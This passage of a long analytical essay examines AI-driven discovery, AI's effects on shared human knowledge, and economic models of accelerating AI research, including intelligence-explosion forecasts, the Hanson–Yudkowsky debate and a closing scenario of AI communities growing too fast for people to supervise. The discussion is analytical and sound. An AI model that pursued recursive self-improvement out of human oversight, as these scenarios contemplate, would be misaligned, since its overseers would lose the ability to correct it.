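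There is good evidence that Mestre's team was first. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, said they had discussed these systems for years and that many people in the field knew about them. The New York Times reviewed messages and figures documenting the research. The evidence that Claude learned of the repeats from Mestre is much weaker. Mestre found the overlap striking but accepted that it could be a coincidence. Two groups that examine the same viruses and public data should reach similar results.

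The ten failed runs count somewhat against a leak. Those agents reached the right enzymes, and a model that had already learned about the repeats would have been more likely to look beside them. But models don't reliably use everything they have learned, so the failed runs don't rule out a leak. Yoon and colleagues also trace the recognition to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA, which suggests that it detected the pattern as it read. Neither finding explains why one agent sent another to that particular stretch of DNA. An outsider would need the training data and the full search records to settle the matter.

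The enzyme discovery looks like the simultaneous inventions that Ogburn and Thomas collected. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a team at Stanford University had independently described a comparable but distinct system, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. The databases were public and several groups were interested in the same enzymes, so someone was likely to publish the finding soon. Without the agents, it would probably have been Mestre, who has since begun to wind down his projects with Claude.

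### Planned reactions and a robotic laboratory

Anthropic's agents passed their findings to people, who did the laboratory work. In 2026 Molecule.one, a company that makes software for planning chemical synthesis, used a robotic laboratory for a set of 384 planned reactions. The first results were poor, and chemists had to make corrections.

A robot can carry out a chemistry experiment exactly as planned and get a poor result for reasons that are unclear. The reaction may not work, an ingredient may not have dissolved, or the instrument may have been unable to detect the product. Chemists learn to tell these causes apart largely by running reactions that fail, but they publish far fewer failures than successes. A model that has learned chemistry from the published literature therefore has little information to help it diagnose a failure. The physicists who tried to copy a laser from published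 papers had much the same problem.

This is better evidence that tacit knowledge matters than that humans are necessary. Chemists made the corrections, but that doesn't prove that only chemists could have made them. A robotic laboratory can record every failed reaction along with the temperatures and quantities, and that data would help a model diagnose the next failure. But 384 reactions are a small sample, and no record would include a condition that nobody had thought to measure.

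### Where people were still needed

Mathematics is the only one of the three fields where a machine can both produce a result and finish checking it. The proof checker Lean can run at any hour and needs no samples. In biology and chemistry, checking a result requires an experiment, which can go only as fast as the material allows, and people must supply the chemicals and maintain the instruments. Amodei has not ruled out letting Claude operate laboratory equipment. That could reduce the number of people involved, but it would not make bacteria grow faster.

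The three cases therefore weaken the human claim to different degrees. In mathematics, people no longer have to check that a proof is valid, but they still decide what to ask and whether a formal statement captures the question. In the experimental sciences, people are still involved at more stages, partly because machines lack practical knowledge and partly because the equipment was built for human hands. Both reasons could matter less as machines gain experience and laboratories become more automated. None of these projects tried to do without people, so they can't show whether that would work.

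They also do not settle the social claim. The enzyme search used hundreds of agents, but only one found the repeats, and Anthropic did not compare the group with a single agent given the same computing time. Most of the contributors to the Yang–Mills proof were earlier mathematicians, whose work the model had already learned.

Announced discoveries are a selected sample, too. OpenAI published only the results it considered significant enough. These covered about 9 percent of the problems it posed, if each family of manuscripts answers one problem, but the model may have solved others that seemed less interesting. Knowing about Anthropic's ten failed searches makes its single success much more informative, but companies rarely report such repetitions. A success also doesn't show how much time AI saved, since that depends on when people would have made the discovery anyway. For the enzyme system,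 the time saved may have been a matter of months.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, has asked OpenAI to publish the problems that its model failed to solve. The list would help show how far the model depends on earlier human work, because mathematicians could check whether it failed more often on problems that lacked such work. Witten's view of the Yang–Mills problem suggests that it would, since he knows of nothing like Balaban's work that could help with the second half and guesses that a solution is still a long way off.

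## What AI use does to the sharing and variety of human knowledge

OpenAI's model could build on Balaban's work because Balaban had spent years on it and published it. AI systems still learn most of what they know from people, so the way people use AI could affect what later people and systems can build on. Muthukrishna and Henrich's three factors are a convenient way to divide the question: how many people are connected, how faithfully they copy, and how much the copies vary. Researchers have measured some of the effects over a few years, but claims about the long run come mostly from modeling.

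### A narrower spread of research topics

The largest body of data is on variety. Hao, Xu and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (2026), analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in six natural sciences. They used a language model to identify, from titles and abstracts, about 311,000 papers that used AI, mostly older kinds of machine learning. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't, and received 4.84 times as many citations. They also became project leaders 1.37 years earlier on average.

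To measure the range of topics, the researchers mapped each paper to a point in a space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They sampled papers that used AI and papers that did not, and measured the distance from the centre of each sample to its most distant paper. The typical distance was 4.63 percent shorter for papers that used AI, and it was shorter in more than 70 percent of about two hundred subfields. Papers that cited the same AI paper also cited each other 22 percent less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. Some of these papers covered very similar subjects without citing each other, which suggests duplicated work.

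Hao and colleagues think the main reason is the availability of data. Scientists used AI much more where data was plentiful, but their use of it was almost unrelated to funding or a topic's earlier popularity.

The paper's summary goes further than this evidence in claiming that AI adoption shrinks the range of topics scientists study. AI papers make up only 0.75 percent of the sample, and comparing them with other papers can't show that science as a whole covers fewer topics than it would without AI. The total range might be unchanged if scientists wrote the AI papers in addition to their other work, but it would shrink if they gave up other topics for data-rich ones, and the extra citations give them a reason to. Hao and colleagues accept that they have not fully established cause and effect.

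### Similar stories and new Go moves

In a 2024 experiment, Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser gave some writers story ideas from a language model. Readers judged these writers' stories more creative, especially when the writers were less creative to begin with, but the stories were also more alike. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) cites a similar result for ideas that people produced with ChatGPT, and follows up Doshi and Hauser's experiment by placing a person at different stages of a writing process that AI otherwise carries out. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) points out that earlier studies tried only a few combinations of tasks, AI systems and users. Those studies show that AI can reduce variety, but not how often it does.

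Professional Go players, by contrast, seem to have become more original. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. After programs overtook the best humans, the professionals made better moves and more often played previously unrecorded ones. The quality of their new moves also improved.

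One likely reason for the difference is how people used the AI. Go players study with a program but compete without it, and the program can evaluate any move they think of, including one their teachers would have rejected. The writers received suggestions but had no comparable way to test their own unusual ideas. Competition may also have helped, since a Go player gains by surprising an opponent. But some of the new moves presumably came from the programs, so it isn't clear how much of the novelty was the players' own.

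### Better copying and less variety

AI may also help people copy each other more accurately. Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) added this effect to Henrich's model in *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*. They assume that AI reduces both the typical shortfall in copying (*α*) and the spread of the results (*β*). Light users ask AI for suggestions but do the work themselves, while heavy users let it produce most of the result. In one comparison, light use reduces *α* by 20 percent and *β* by 5 percent, and heavy use halves both.

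Henrich's formula shows the consequences. Suppose that 1,000 learners copy the best person available, and that *α* is 5 and *β* is 1 without AI. The last two columns compare the learners' skill with that of the person they copied.

| AI use | *α* | *β* | Average learner | Best learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 1 | −4.4 | +2.5 |
| Light | 4 | 0.95 | −3.5 | +3.1 |
| Heavy | 2.5 | 0.5 | −2.2 | +1.2 |

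Heavy users do best on average at first, so people who compare themselves with their neighbours will tend to choose heavy use. But the next generation copies the best learner, and the best learner among heavy users is less skilled. With these numbers, light users are ahead on average by the second generation. In Zhong and colleagues' simulations, where AI use had to spread from a tenth of the population, light use took the lead after 18 generations. Light use became the dominant habit only when people learned mostly within their own group, because heavy use then spread more slowly.

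This forecast depends on assumed percentages, and different percentages could reverse it. If heavy use halved *α* but cut *β* by less than a third, it would speed up progress compared with no AI. Zhong and colleagues also mention that AI might let people complete rounds of learning faster. In the example, heavy users would keep pace with light users if they completed two and a half times as many rounds in the same period.

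### Fewer questions in public

People also learn from strangers' answers, and programmers used to find many such answers on the website Stack Overflow. *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026) reports that new questions there fell from 108,563 in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, to 25,566 in December 2024.

Basic questions declined fastest. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, had an AI system grade a sample of 54,600 questions from 2020 to 2025 by difficulty. The share of advanced questions rose from 15 to 53.8 percent, while the share of basic ones fell from about 33 to 6.7 percent. The share of advanced questions can rise even if people ask fewer of them. If the total fell by three quarters, then for every 100 questions asked earlier, the number of advanced ones would have fallen from 15 to about 13, and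 the number of basic ones from 33 to about 2.

Other readers lose little when nobody posts the hundredth version of an easy question. The decline may matter more for recruitment. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) cites evidence that it was concentrated among newer users, some of whom would presumably have gone on to answer other people's questions.

Evidence from other sites is weaker. *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026) describes a forum for programmers who work with the cryptocurrency Ethereum. They asked 8,316 questions in 2022 and 873 in 2025, and the typical wait for a first answer rose from 3.35 to 12.83 hours. But questions had already dropped by 64 percent during an earlier slump in the cryptocurrency market, and ChatGPT arrived during another slump, so the market may explain some of the later decline.

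*Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compared 26 Reddit communities that give practical advice with 90 hobby communities, over matching six-month periods before and after ChatGPT's release. Posts in the advice communities rose by an estimated 5.1 percent relative to the hobby communities, and the data rule out a fall of more than 3.4 percent. The same analysis on 66 earlier dates, when ChatGPT could have had no effect, often produced apparent effects as large as those in published studies, because posting trends in different kinds of communities had been diverging for years.

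This is a good reason to distrust small estimates, including some for Stack Overflow, but it is less convincing as an explanation of that site's whole decline. Ibrahim and Zaki describe the fastest drift, about 18 percent a year, in communities devoted to idle curiosity. A site shrinking at that rate would still have two thirds of its questions after two years, but Stack Overflow had less than a quarter. Their main comparison also covers only the first six months, when far fewer people used AI.

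A fall in public questions does not show that people have stopped working things out. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, suggest that some of the reasoning has moved to private chats and company websites. But other people can't learn from a private chat unless someone publishes the result. The AI company may be able to learn from it, but then the knowledge reaches other people only through the company's products.

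### Whether experts still need to meet

Private access to an AI system can also give people expertise they lack. Kallel and El Louadi cite a field study in which customer-support workers resolved problems faster with AI help, and the less experienced workers gained the most. In Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' model, someone who learns every field knows only a little about each. An AI system that knows many fields would let a specialist draw on the others without losing depth in their own.

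Bentley argued in 2026 that innovation requires bringing together different kinds of expertise. AI could help by translating between fields, or it could give people less reason to talk to each other. They might then miss the kind of help that Collins's laser builders got from an experienced visitor, who noticed a problem they would not have thought to ask about. An AI system could do the same if it had learned from enough working lasers and someone showed it the whole apparatus, but it would probably miss the problem if it only answered the builders' questions.

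Hao and colleagues found that teams using AI had on average 1.33 (19 percent) fewer members. That fits the worry about fewer meetings, but AI may just have taken over routine data processing, while the remaining members talked to each other as much as before.

### Findings that two companies kept back

Sometimes people who know something decide not to share it. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and said they would not publish their methods. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

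Anthropic had been much more open in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. HAWK's developers withdrew it from a US standards competition the next day, according to ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken*. As the blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains, the HAWK attack was easy to verify because anyone could run the code and see whether it recovered the secret keys.

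The July attacks didn't affect any system in use, but the December weaknesses do affect cryptography that people rely on. Publishing the details immediately would have helped attackers before anyone could replace that cryptography. The companies say the newer US standards use different mathematics, and they plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027.

But secrecy also prevents other cryptographers from checking or learning from the findings. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) objects that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails is becoming the private property of two companies and the officials they consult. The National Security Agency reportedly went further and asked both companies to suspend their research, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses'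 but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The companies replied by citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

That is a good argument for continuing the research, but it also means that secrecy does little more than give time for repairs, since adversaries are likely to find the weaknesses anyway. A delay of some months therefore seems reasonable. The case for secrecy will weaken as more systems switch, though some messages that attackers have already recorded may remain at risk. The companies gave no publication date in their statement.

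### Who learns the difficult skills

A field that trains too few newcomers may take decades to recover, whereas cryptographers who keep a method secret can still publish it later. If AI discouraged people from becoming mathematicians, for example, fewer people could judge whether a formal statement captures the original question. Lean can check a proof of the statement, but it can't make that judgment.

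Hao and colleagues found that teams in the natural sciences that used AI had an average of 1.99 junior scientists, compared with 2.89 on teams that did not. But junior scientists who used AI were more likely to go on to lead a project. AI may therefore help the careers of junior scientists who get a place on a team while reducing the number of places. Over several decades, that reduction could leave fewer people with practical experience to pass on.

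It is harder to measure whether people who use AI learn less. Kallel and El Louadi describe an experiment in which people who had written essays with a language model later did worse without it than people who had never used one. They consider this weak evidence because the study was small, short, and limited to one kind of task.

### A model of knowledge collapse

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, use a mathematical model to study where such changes could lead. Doctors illustrate their argument. A doctor needs both general knowledge of diseases, which the whole profession shares, and knowledge of the particular patient. By working through a difficult case, the doctor learns about the patient and also adds a little to what the profession knows. But the doctor's effort depends only on the benefit of learning about the patient, because one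 person's contribution to the shared knowledge is negligible.

Then an AI system starts to give accurate advice about each patient. Doctors have less reason to work cases out for themselves, so they add less to the shared stock of knowledge. Because diseases and treatments keep changing, that stock shrinks unless people renew it. Knowledge of a patient is hard to use without knowledge of diseases, so as the stock shrinks, working through a case becomes less rewarding and doctors make even less effort.

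If *X* is the accuracy of the shared knowledge, *E* is what people's effort adds and *D* is how much the world changes, the accuracy in the next period is

1 / (*D* + 1 / (*X* + *E*))

With *D* at 0.05 and *E* at 1, *X* settles at 4. If AI permanently halved people's contributions, *X* would fall to about 2.9 and settle there. Knowledge would collapse only if people responded to the decline by making even less effort.

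Whether the stock *X* can collapse depends on how strongly people cut their effort when the reward for it falls. When *X* is already very small, halving it reduces the reward to about 71 percent of its previous level, and the effort needed to maintain the stock falls to a quarter. If each 1 percent fall in the reward reduces effort by about 4 percent, effort also falls to a quarter, since 0.71⁴ is about 0.25. If people respond more strongly than this, a small stock dwindles to nothing, and sufficiently accurate AI causes a collapse from any starting point. If they respond less strongly, the stock never disappears, but more accurate AI still reduces it. In both cases, AI advice beyond some level of accuracy makes people worse off in the long run.

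With a response that strong, a 10 percent fall in the reward would cut effort by about a third. Kallel and El Louadi point out that nobody has measured the real figure. It probably differs between professions. Acemoglu and colleagues note that medicine requires years of training whatever the immediate reward, which would make effort less responsive. Volunteers on Stack Overflow can stop whenever they like, so their effort may be more responsive.

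The result also depends on how AI affects the shared stock of general knowledge. In the basic model, AI adds nothing to this stock and does not help people pool what they learn. If AI does add something, the stock can't fall to zero. In the numerical example, an AI contribution of 1 would keep *X* at 4 even if people contributed nothing. The researchers recognise that AI can do this where a computer can check the results, as in games and formal proofs. After the mathematical discoveries of 2026, the assumption that AI adds nothing looks wrong for mathematics, although a proof that nobody understands may add less than its length suggests.

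Better pooling also makes a collapse less likely, and could offset the loss of effort if pooling improved quickly enough as AI became more accurate. How the pooling works matters too. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, find that replacing specialised local AI systems with a single global one makes people's learning worse in at least one respect.

A collapse also becomes impossible if people's contributions to general knowledge don't depend on the effort they put into their own cases. Universities partly separate the two by paying people to do research that anyone can use. The model therefore fits a forum, where people share solutions to their own problems, better than it fits a research institute.

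In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model's generations never overlap. Each generation inherits the shared stock of knowledge, but the model has no experienced people who continue to teach. Robbins argues that adding them would change the conclusions about stability.

People can also learn when to stop relying on AI. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) discusses simulations of Rogers' paradox, in which copying spreads because it is easier than learning firsthand, but leaves the population no better off, since too few people still find things out for themselves. The paradox persists when people can copy from AI, but disappears if people whose copying fails then learn the skill themselves. To do this, they must notice the failure and still know how to learn without help.

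Acemoglu and colleagues propose that regulators could deliberately limit the accuracy of AI advice so that people still have reasons to learn. Kallel and El Louadi consider this politically infeasible and would rather improve how people pool human knowledge that others have checked. Their proposal is safer while nobody knows how strongly accurate AI advice discourages learning. Better pooling helps in the model whether or not a collapse is near, whereas less accurate medical advice would harm patients immediately and may never bring a benefit.

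## How fast and how widely AI-driven progress could spread: economic reasoning

Acemoglu and colleagues ask what happens to knowledge when people put less effort into it. Economists who study research use a related equation, which can show what would happen if machines put in far more effort than people ever have. Who would benefit is a separate question, because a company that makes discoveries quickly may keep them to itself.

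### The research equation

Let *A* be the level of a technology, such as the number of transistors on a chip, and *S* the effort that goes into research on it. The growth rate of *A* is

*c* × *S*ᵖ × *A*^−*q*

where *c* is a constant. The exponent *p* is the allowance for duplicated work, which Bloom and colleagues set at 0.75. The exponent *q* measures how quickly further improvements become harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, growth slows as *A* rises.

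Now suppose that AI systems do the research and that better technology supports proportionally more of them. *S* then rises in step with *A*, and the growth rate is proportional to

*A*^(*p* − *q*)

If *p* is larger than *q*, each advance speeds up the next. If *p* is smaller, growth slows even though research effort keeps rising. If they are equal, growth continues at a constant percentage rate.

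Growth that speeds up can still be slow for a long time. With *p* at 0.75 and *q* at 0.5, each doubling of *A* takes 16 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes ten years, the growth rate takes about 57 years to rise tenfold, and by then *A* has risen 10,000-fold. Under the formula, *A* reaches infinity about six years later.

Estimates of *q* depend heavily on what one measures. Chip density rose about three-million-fold at a steady rate while research effort rose 18-fold, which gives a *q* of about 0.15 if *p* is 0.75. Research productivity across the whole US economy has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s, which gives a *q* of about 2 if the economy's overall efficiency roughly quadrupled in that time. Growth would speed up under the chip estimate but slow down under the economy-wide one.

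The two results are compatible, because doubling the efficiency of a whole economy is a much larger achievement than doubling the number of transistors on a chip. Doubling the economy's efficiency might also support far more than twice as much AI research. If a 1 percent rise in *A* brings an *m* percent rise in *S*, growth speeds up when *m* × *p* exceeds *q*. Past research budgets are little help in estimating *m*, because nobody could turn better technology directly into more researchers.

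### Steps that do not speed up

The equation treats research as a single activity, but a project involves thinking, building equipment and waiting for results. Suppose a project takes 100 days and AI makes 90 days of that work 1,000 times faster. Those 90 days shrink to 0.09, but the other 10 remain, so the whole project runs about 9.9 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 10 days, so it could run at most 10 times faster. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) uses a version of this argument from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues.

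Programmers call this rule Amdahl's law. For example, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the limiting step at Anthropic in 2026 as Claude wrote more of the company's code.

The slow part could also get faster. If a robotic laboratory made the last tenth of the project three times faster, the whole would run about 29 times faster. Once everything else is fast, engineers have strong reasons to speed up whatever is still slow. Researchers can also think longer before each experiment and run fewer of them, though this doesn't help when a patient has to take a drug for a year before anyone knows whether it works.

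The rule also shows why the amount of code is a poor measure of progress. Thomas Kwa of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, considers programmers who spend half their time coding. If every piece of code required as much other work as before, even instant coding would only double their output. A much larger rise would suggest that they now write code they would not have bothered with before. For instance, they might test more product ideas without finding good ones any more often. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

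### A century of progress in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse forecast that AI able to replace human researchers would drive a century of technological progress in less than ten years. They estimate that the computing power available for running AI models grows 2.5-fold a year, while the computing power needed to run a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year. Together, these trends would let companies run 25 times as many AI researchers each year as the year before, whereas human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year.

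If AI effort had just caught up with human effort, total research effort would therefore rise about 13-fold in the following year.

The research equation allows a rough check of the forecast. At 4 percent a year, human research effort would grow about 50-fold in a century. Fitting that century's progress into a decade would require the same 50-fold growth, multiplied by the extra effort needed to make progress ten times faster throughout. With *p* at 0.75, a tenfold faster pace takes about 22 times the effort, so effort would have to reach about 1,100 times today's level by the end of the decade. AI effort that grew 25-fold a year would reach that level a little over two years after matching human effort. The result does not depend on *q*, because the fast decade covers the same discoveries as the slow century.

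This leaves a wide margin for error in the growth rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect some slowdown. They think the largest training runs could use about 10,000 times more computing power before developers reach limits such as electricity supply. If efficiency then improved only fivefold a year, AI effort would still grow more than 12-fold a year and reach the required level in about three years.

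The forecast is more vulnerable to errors in two other assumptions. The first is that AI effort will catch up with human effort, which requires AI systems that can do a researcher's whole job. The tenfold annual saving applies to abilities that models already have, and does not show that they will acquire the missing ones. The second is that research depends mainly on thinking. By the rule for the 100-day project, a century of progress can fit into a decade only if at least about nine-tenths of the work can be sped up.

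That share varies between fields, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the speed-up to vary too, with the fastest progress in mathematics, computer science and computational biology, and slower progress in drug development and particle physics. Their forecast is therefore more plausible for software than for medicine.

They also worry that people would still have to make some decisions at the usual human speed. If the events of the last century had happened ten times faster, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

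### Doubts about sustained acceleration

Thorstad argues against a stronger forecast, that machines will improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they are many times more intelligent than people. In one of Bostrom's models, machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad argues that such claims require unusually strong evidence, and that their defenders have not supplied it.

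One of Thorstad's reasons is falling research productivity. US regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. AI researchers would also find the easiest discoveries first. This is a good argument that *q* is above zero, but not that it is large enough to outweigh the growth in AI effort.

Thorstad also points out that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction and other tasks. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. But whether gains look linear depends on the scale used to measure them. In chess, each 400-point gain in rating multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential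 rise in those odds. Without an agreed unit of intelligence, neither side can show whether intelligence grows linearly or exponentially.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think that people and organisations will change more slowly and so determine when society feels the effects. They treat such delays, like the years that clinical trials take, as a problem to work on, and ask whether computer simulations could replace some tests or whether regulators could work differently.

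They also see a growing gap between AI performance on tasks whose results are easy to check and on open-ended tasks. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. The forecast of a century of progress in a decade requires AI that can replace researchers, and this result is direct evidence that those agents could not. It is weaker evidence about how much AI can speed up research, because AI can make a human researcher much faster without being able to write a good paper alone.

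### How much of AI research AI already does

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August. The share was about 1 percent in March, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of its AI R&D work Claude had led. A model's ratings may be generous, and people can disagree about what counts as leading a project. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that people still supervised the work and that none of what Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

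The figure is also a poor measure of speed. If Claude did its 26 percent instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. Any larger speedup would have to come from help with the work that people still lead.

To measure the overall gain, METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that by October 2026 the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's index of test scores, models improved 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The blogger thezvi quotes METR's main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

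Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. If the pace has doubled, it would have risen about 1.2-fold without AI. METR learned that most of AI's contribution came from assisting people, which fits the calculation from the 26 percent figure.

The estimate of a doubling is very uncertain. Lorica notes that the result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison. The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, where Kapoor and colleagues would expect the fastest gains.

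Outsiders cannot examine most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed more than half of what METR had found most informative. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, had already warned that the public depends on what companies choose to release, and that an intelligence explosion might be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

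Employees' own estimates are much higher. In informal polls, Anthropic staff said that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered these answers very weak evidence. They do not necessarily conflict with a doubling of overall progress, because if 55 percent of the work became 12 times faster and the rest stayed the same, the work as a whole would go about twice as fast.

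The same arithmetic helps clarify a dispute about an earlier model, Claude Mythos. Anthropic estimated that staff productivity would have to rise about ten times more than it had observed before overall progress doubled. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets this as roughly 40-fold faster work and argues that about fivefold would be enough. Work that is 40 times faster doubles overall speed if it covers 51 percent of the process, while work that is five times faster does so if it covers about 63 percent. A fairly small disagreement about the share of research that is human labour can therefore lead to a very large one about how capable AI must become.

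### Computing power and experiments

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, so computing power could limit progress even if the rest of their work speeds up. The Decoder reports that in Anthropic's scenario of full self-improvement, in which AI systems train their own successors, computing power is the only limit on the pace of progress.

That limit is looser if thinking can partly replace experiments. If every idea needs a test of fixed size, 100 times as many AI researchers sharing the same computing power make no extra progress. If progress instead depends on the square root of the product of thinking and experiments, they make ten times as much, because they choose better experiments and learn more from each.

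METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. This counts against the view that progress can speed up only when computing power grows faster. It does not show that thinking could keep replacing experiments indefinitely, because Anthropic's computing power was still growing. METR also saw no sign that computing power, data or algorithms would become a major bottleneck over the next 12 months. But METR changed its view several times during the investigation, and Anthropic removed the detailed analysis.

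Over a longer period, developers would need more chips, power stations and factories, which take time to build. Thorstad doubts that anyone could make all of those processes thousands of times more efficient at once. Software could improve a great deal before these limits take effect, so a period of fast progress might end before it reaches the physical economy.

### Small shared innovations or a few private ones

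If AI accelerates research, one company might gain most of the advantage. Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this in 2008 in blog posts later republished as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought a self-improving AI system could pull far ahead of the rest of the world within weeks or even hours. Hanson expected progress to remain spread across many competitors.

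Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that had found a set of tools useful for improving each other. It would keep its improvements secret, use each one to make the next, and then emerge with costs so low that it could dominate most industries. Hanson asked what evidence would persuade an investor that this could work. He pointed out that tools often improve each other, but these bursts of improvement usually run out quickly. In his view, only three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

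The closest real case Hanson knew was that of the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. His team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, years before most people had heard of them. Yet the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that a few great insights are seldom enough, because tools also need thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

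Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's case lacked what he called recursivity, in which a competitor quickly uses its output to improve itself further. A better mouse helped Engelbart's engineers a little, but it did not make them better at thinking. An AI system that improved its own design would also be better at making the next improvement. Hanson did not see why this would give AI systems a greater cumulative advantage than teams of people with tools.

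They agreed on many of the factors that would decide the matter. One is what Hanson called lumpy design, in which quality depends on a few crucial choices. Suppose a project makes 100 choices, each with an even chance of being good, and scores one point for each good one. The average score is 50, and only about one project in 35 reaches 60. If the same 100 points depend on just four choices, one project in 16 gets all of them right and scores twice the average. Competitors would find a lead that large much harder to overcome.

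Hanson's other main factor was how easily information leaks. Competitors who can see what works will copy it, as iron producers in Cleveland did with each other's furnaces. Hanson thought farming and industry spread to many groups mainly because information had become much harder to contain than in earlier transitions.

### Returns on thinking

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, restated the disagreement as one about returns on investment. A system that thinks can use some of its effort to become better at thinking, and the disagreement is over how much improvement that effort produces.

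Yudkowsky introduces the idea with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Let *k* be the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. A chain reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. Fermi's reactor had a *k* of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly because 0.6 percent of the neutrons arrived late, after other particles had decayed. If all the neutrons had been released immediately, the same *k* would have doubled the output every tenth of a second.

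For AI, a *k* below 1 would mean that self-improvement fizzles out. Suppose gains grow only with the logarithm of effort. A system that puts in a million units of effort gains 6 (the base-10 logarithm of a million). If it reinvests that gain and puts in 1,000,006 units, it gains 6.000003, so the reinvestment adds almost nothing. A *k* slightly above 1 would resemble the world economy, where people reinvest what they earn and growth is roughly exponential. Yudkowsky attributes this view to Hanson and says it implies that no single AI system would matter much compared with billions of people and other machines.

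Yudkowsky expects a *k* well above 1. His main reason is that human ancestors became much more intelligent without each improvement taking evolution exponentially longer. An AI system could also improve its software and run on more computers, whereas people have never been able to use their discoveries to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons.

Evolution is weak evidence about engineering, and Yudkowsky calls his own comparison greatly oversimplified. The delayed neutrons in his fission example are more useful because they show how delays affect the speed of a chain reaction, although he warns against treating the example as an argument by analogy. A new algorithm can help AI researchers within days, but a better chip can't help until a factory makes it. Two companies could therefore get the same eventual return on their research but progress at very different speeds, depending on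 how much of that return comes from software.

### A community that outgrows its partners

J. Storrs Hall's scenario combines parts of both positions. In it, AI systems trade with people at first and later mostly with each other. Like Hanson, Hall thinks an AI system does better in an economy than alone, but he also thinks the community of AI systems could grow very quickly. According to Sotala, he imagines it expanding from the equivalent of 30,000 people to about 5 billion in a decade.

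That is about 3.3-fold growth a year. At the 25-fold rate in MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast, the same expansion would take less than four years. Hall also thinks that new ideas could spread through such a community in minutes, too fast for people to supervise.

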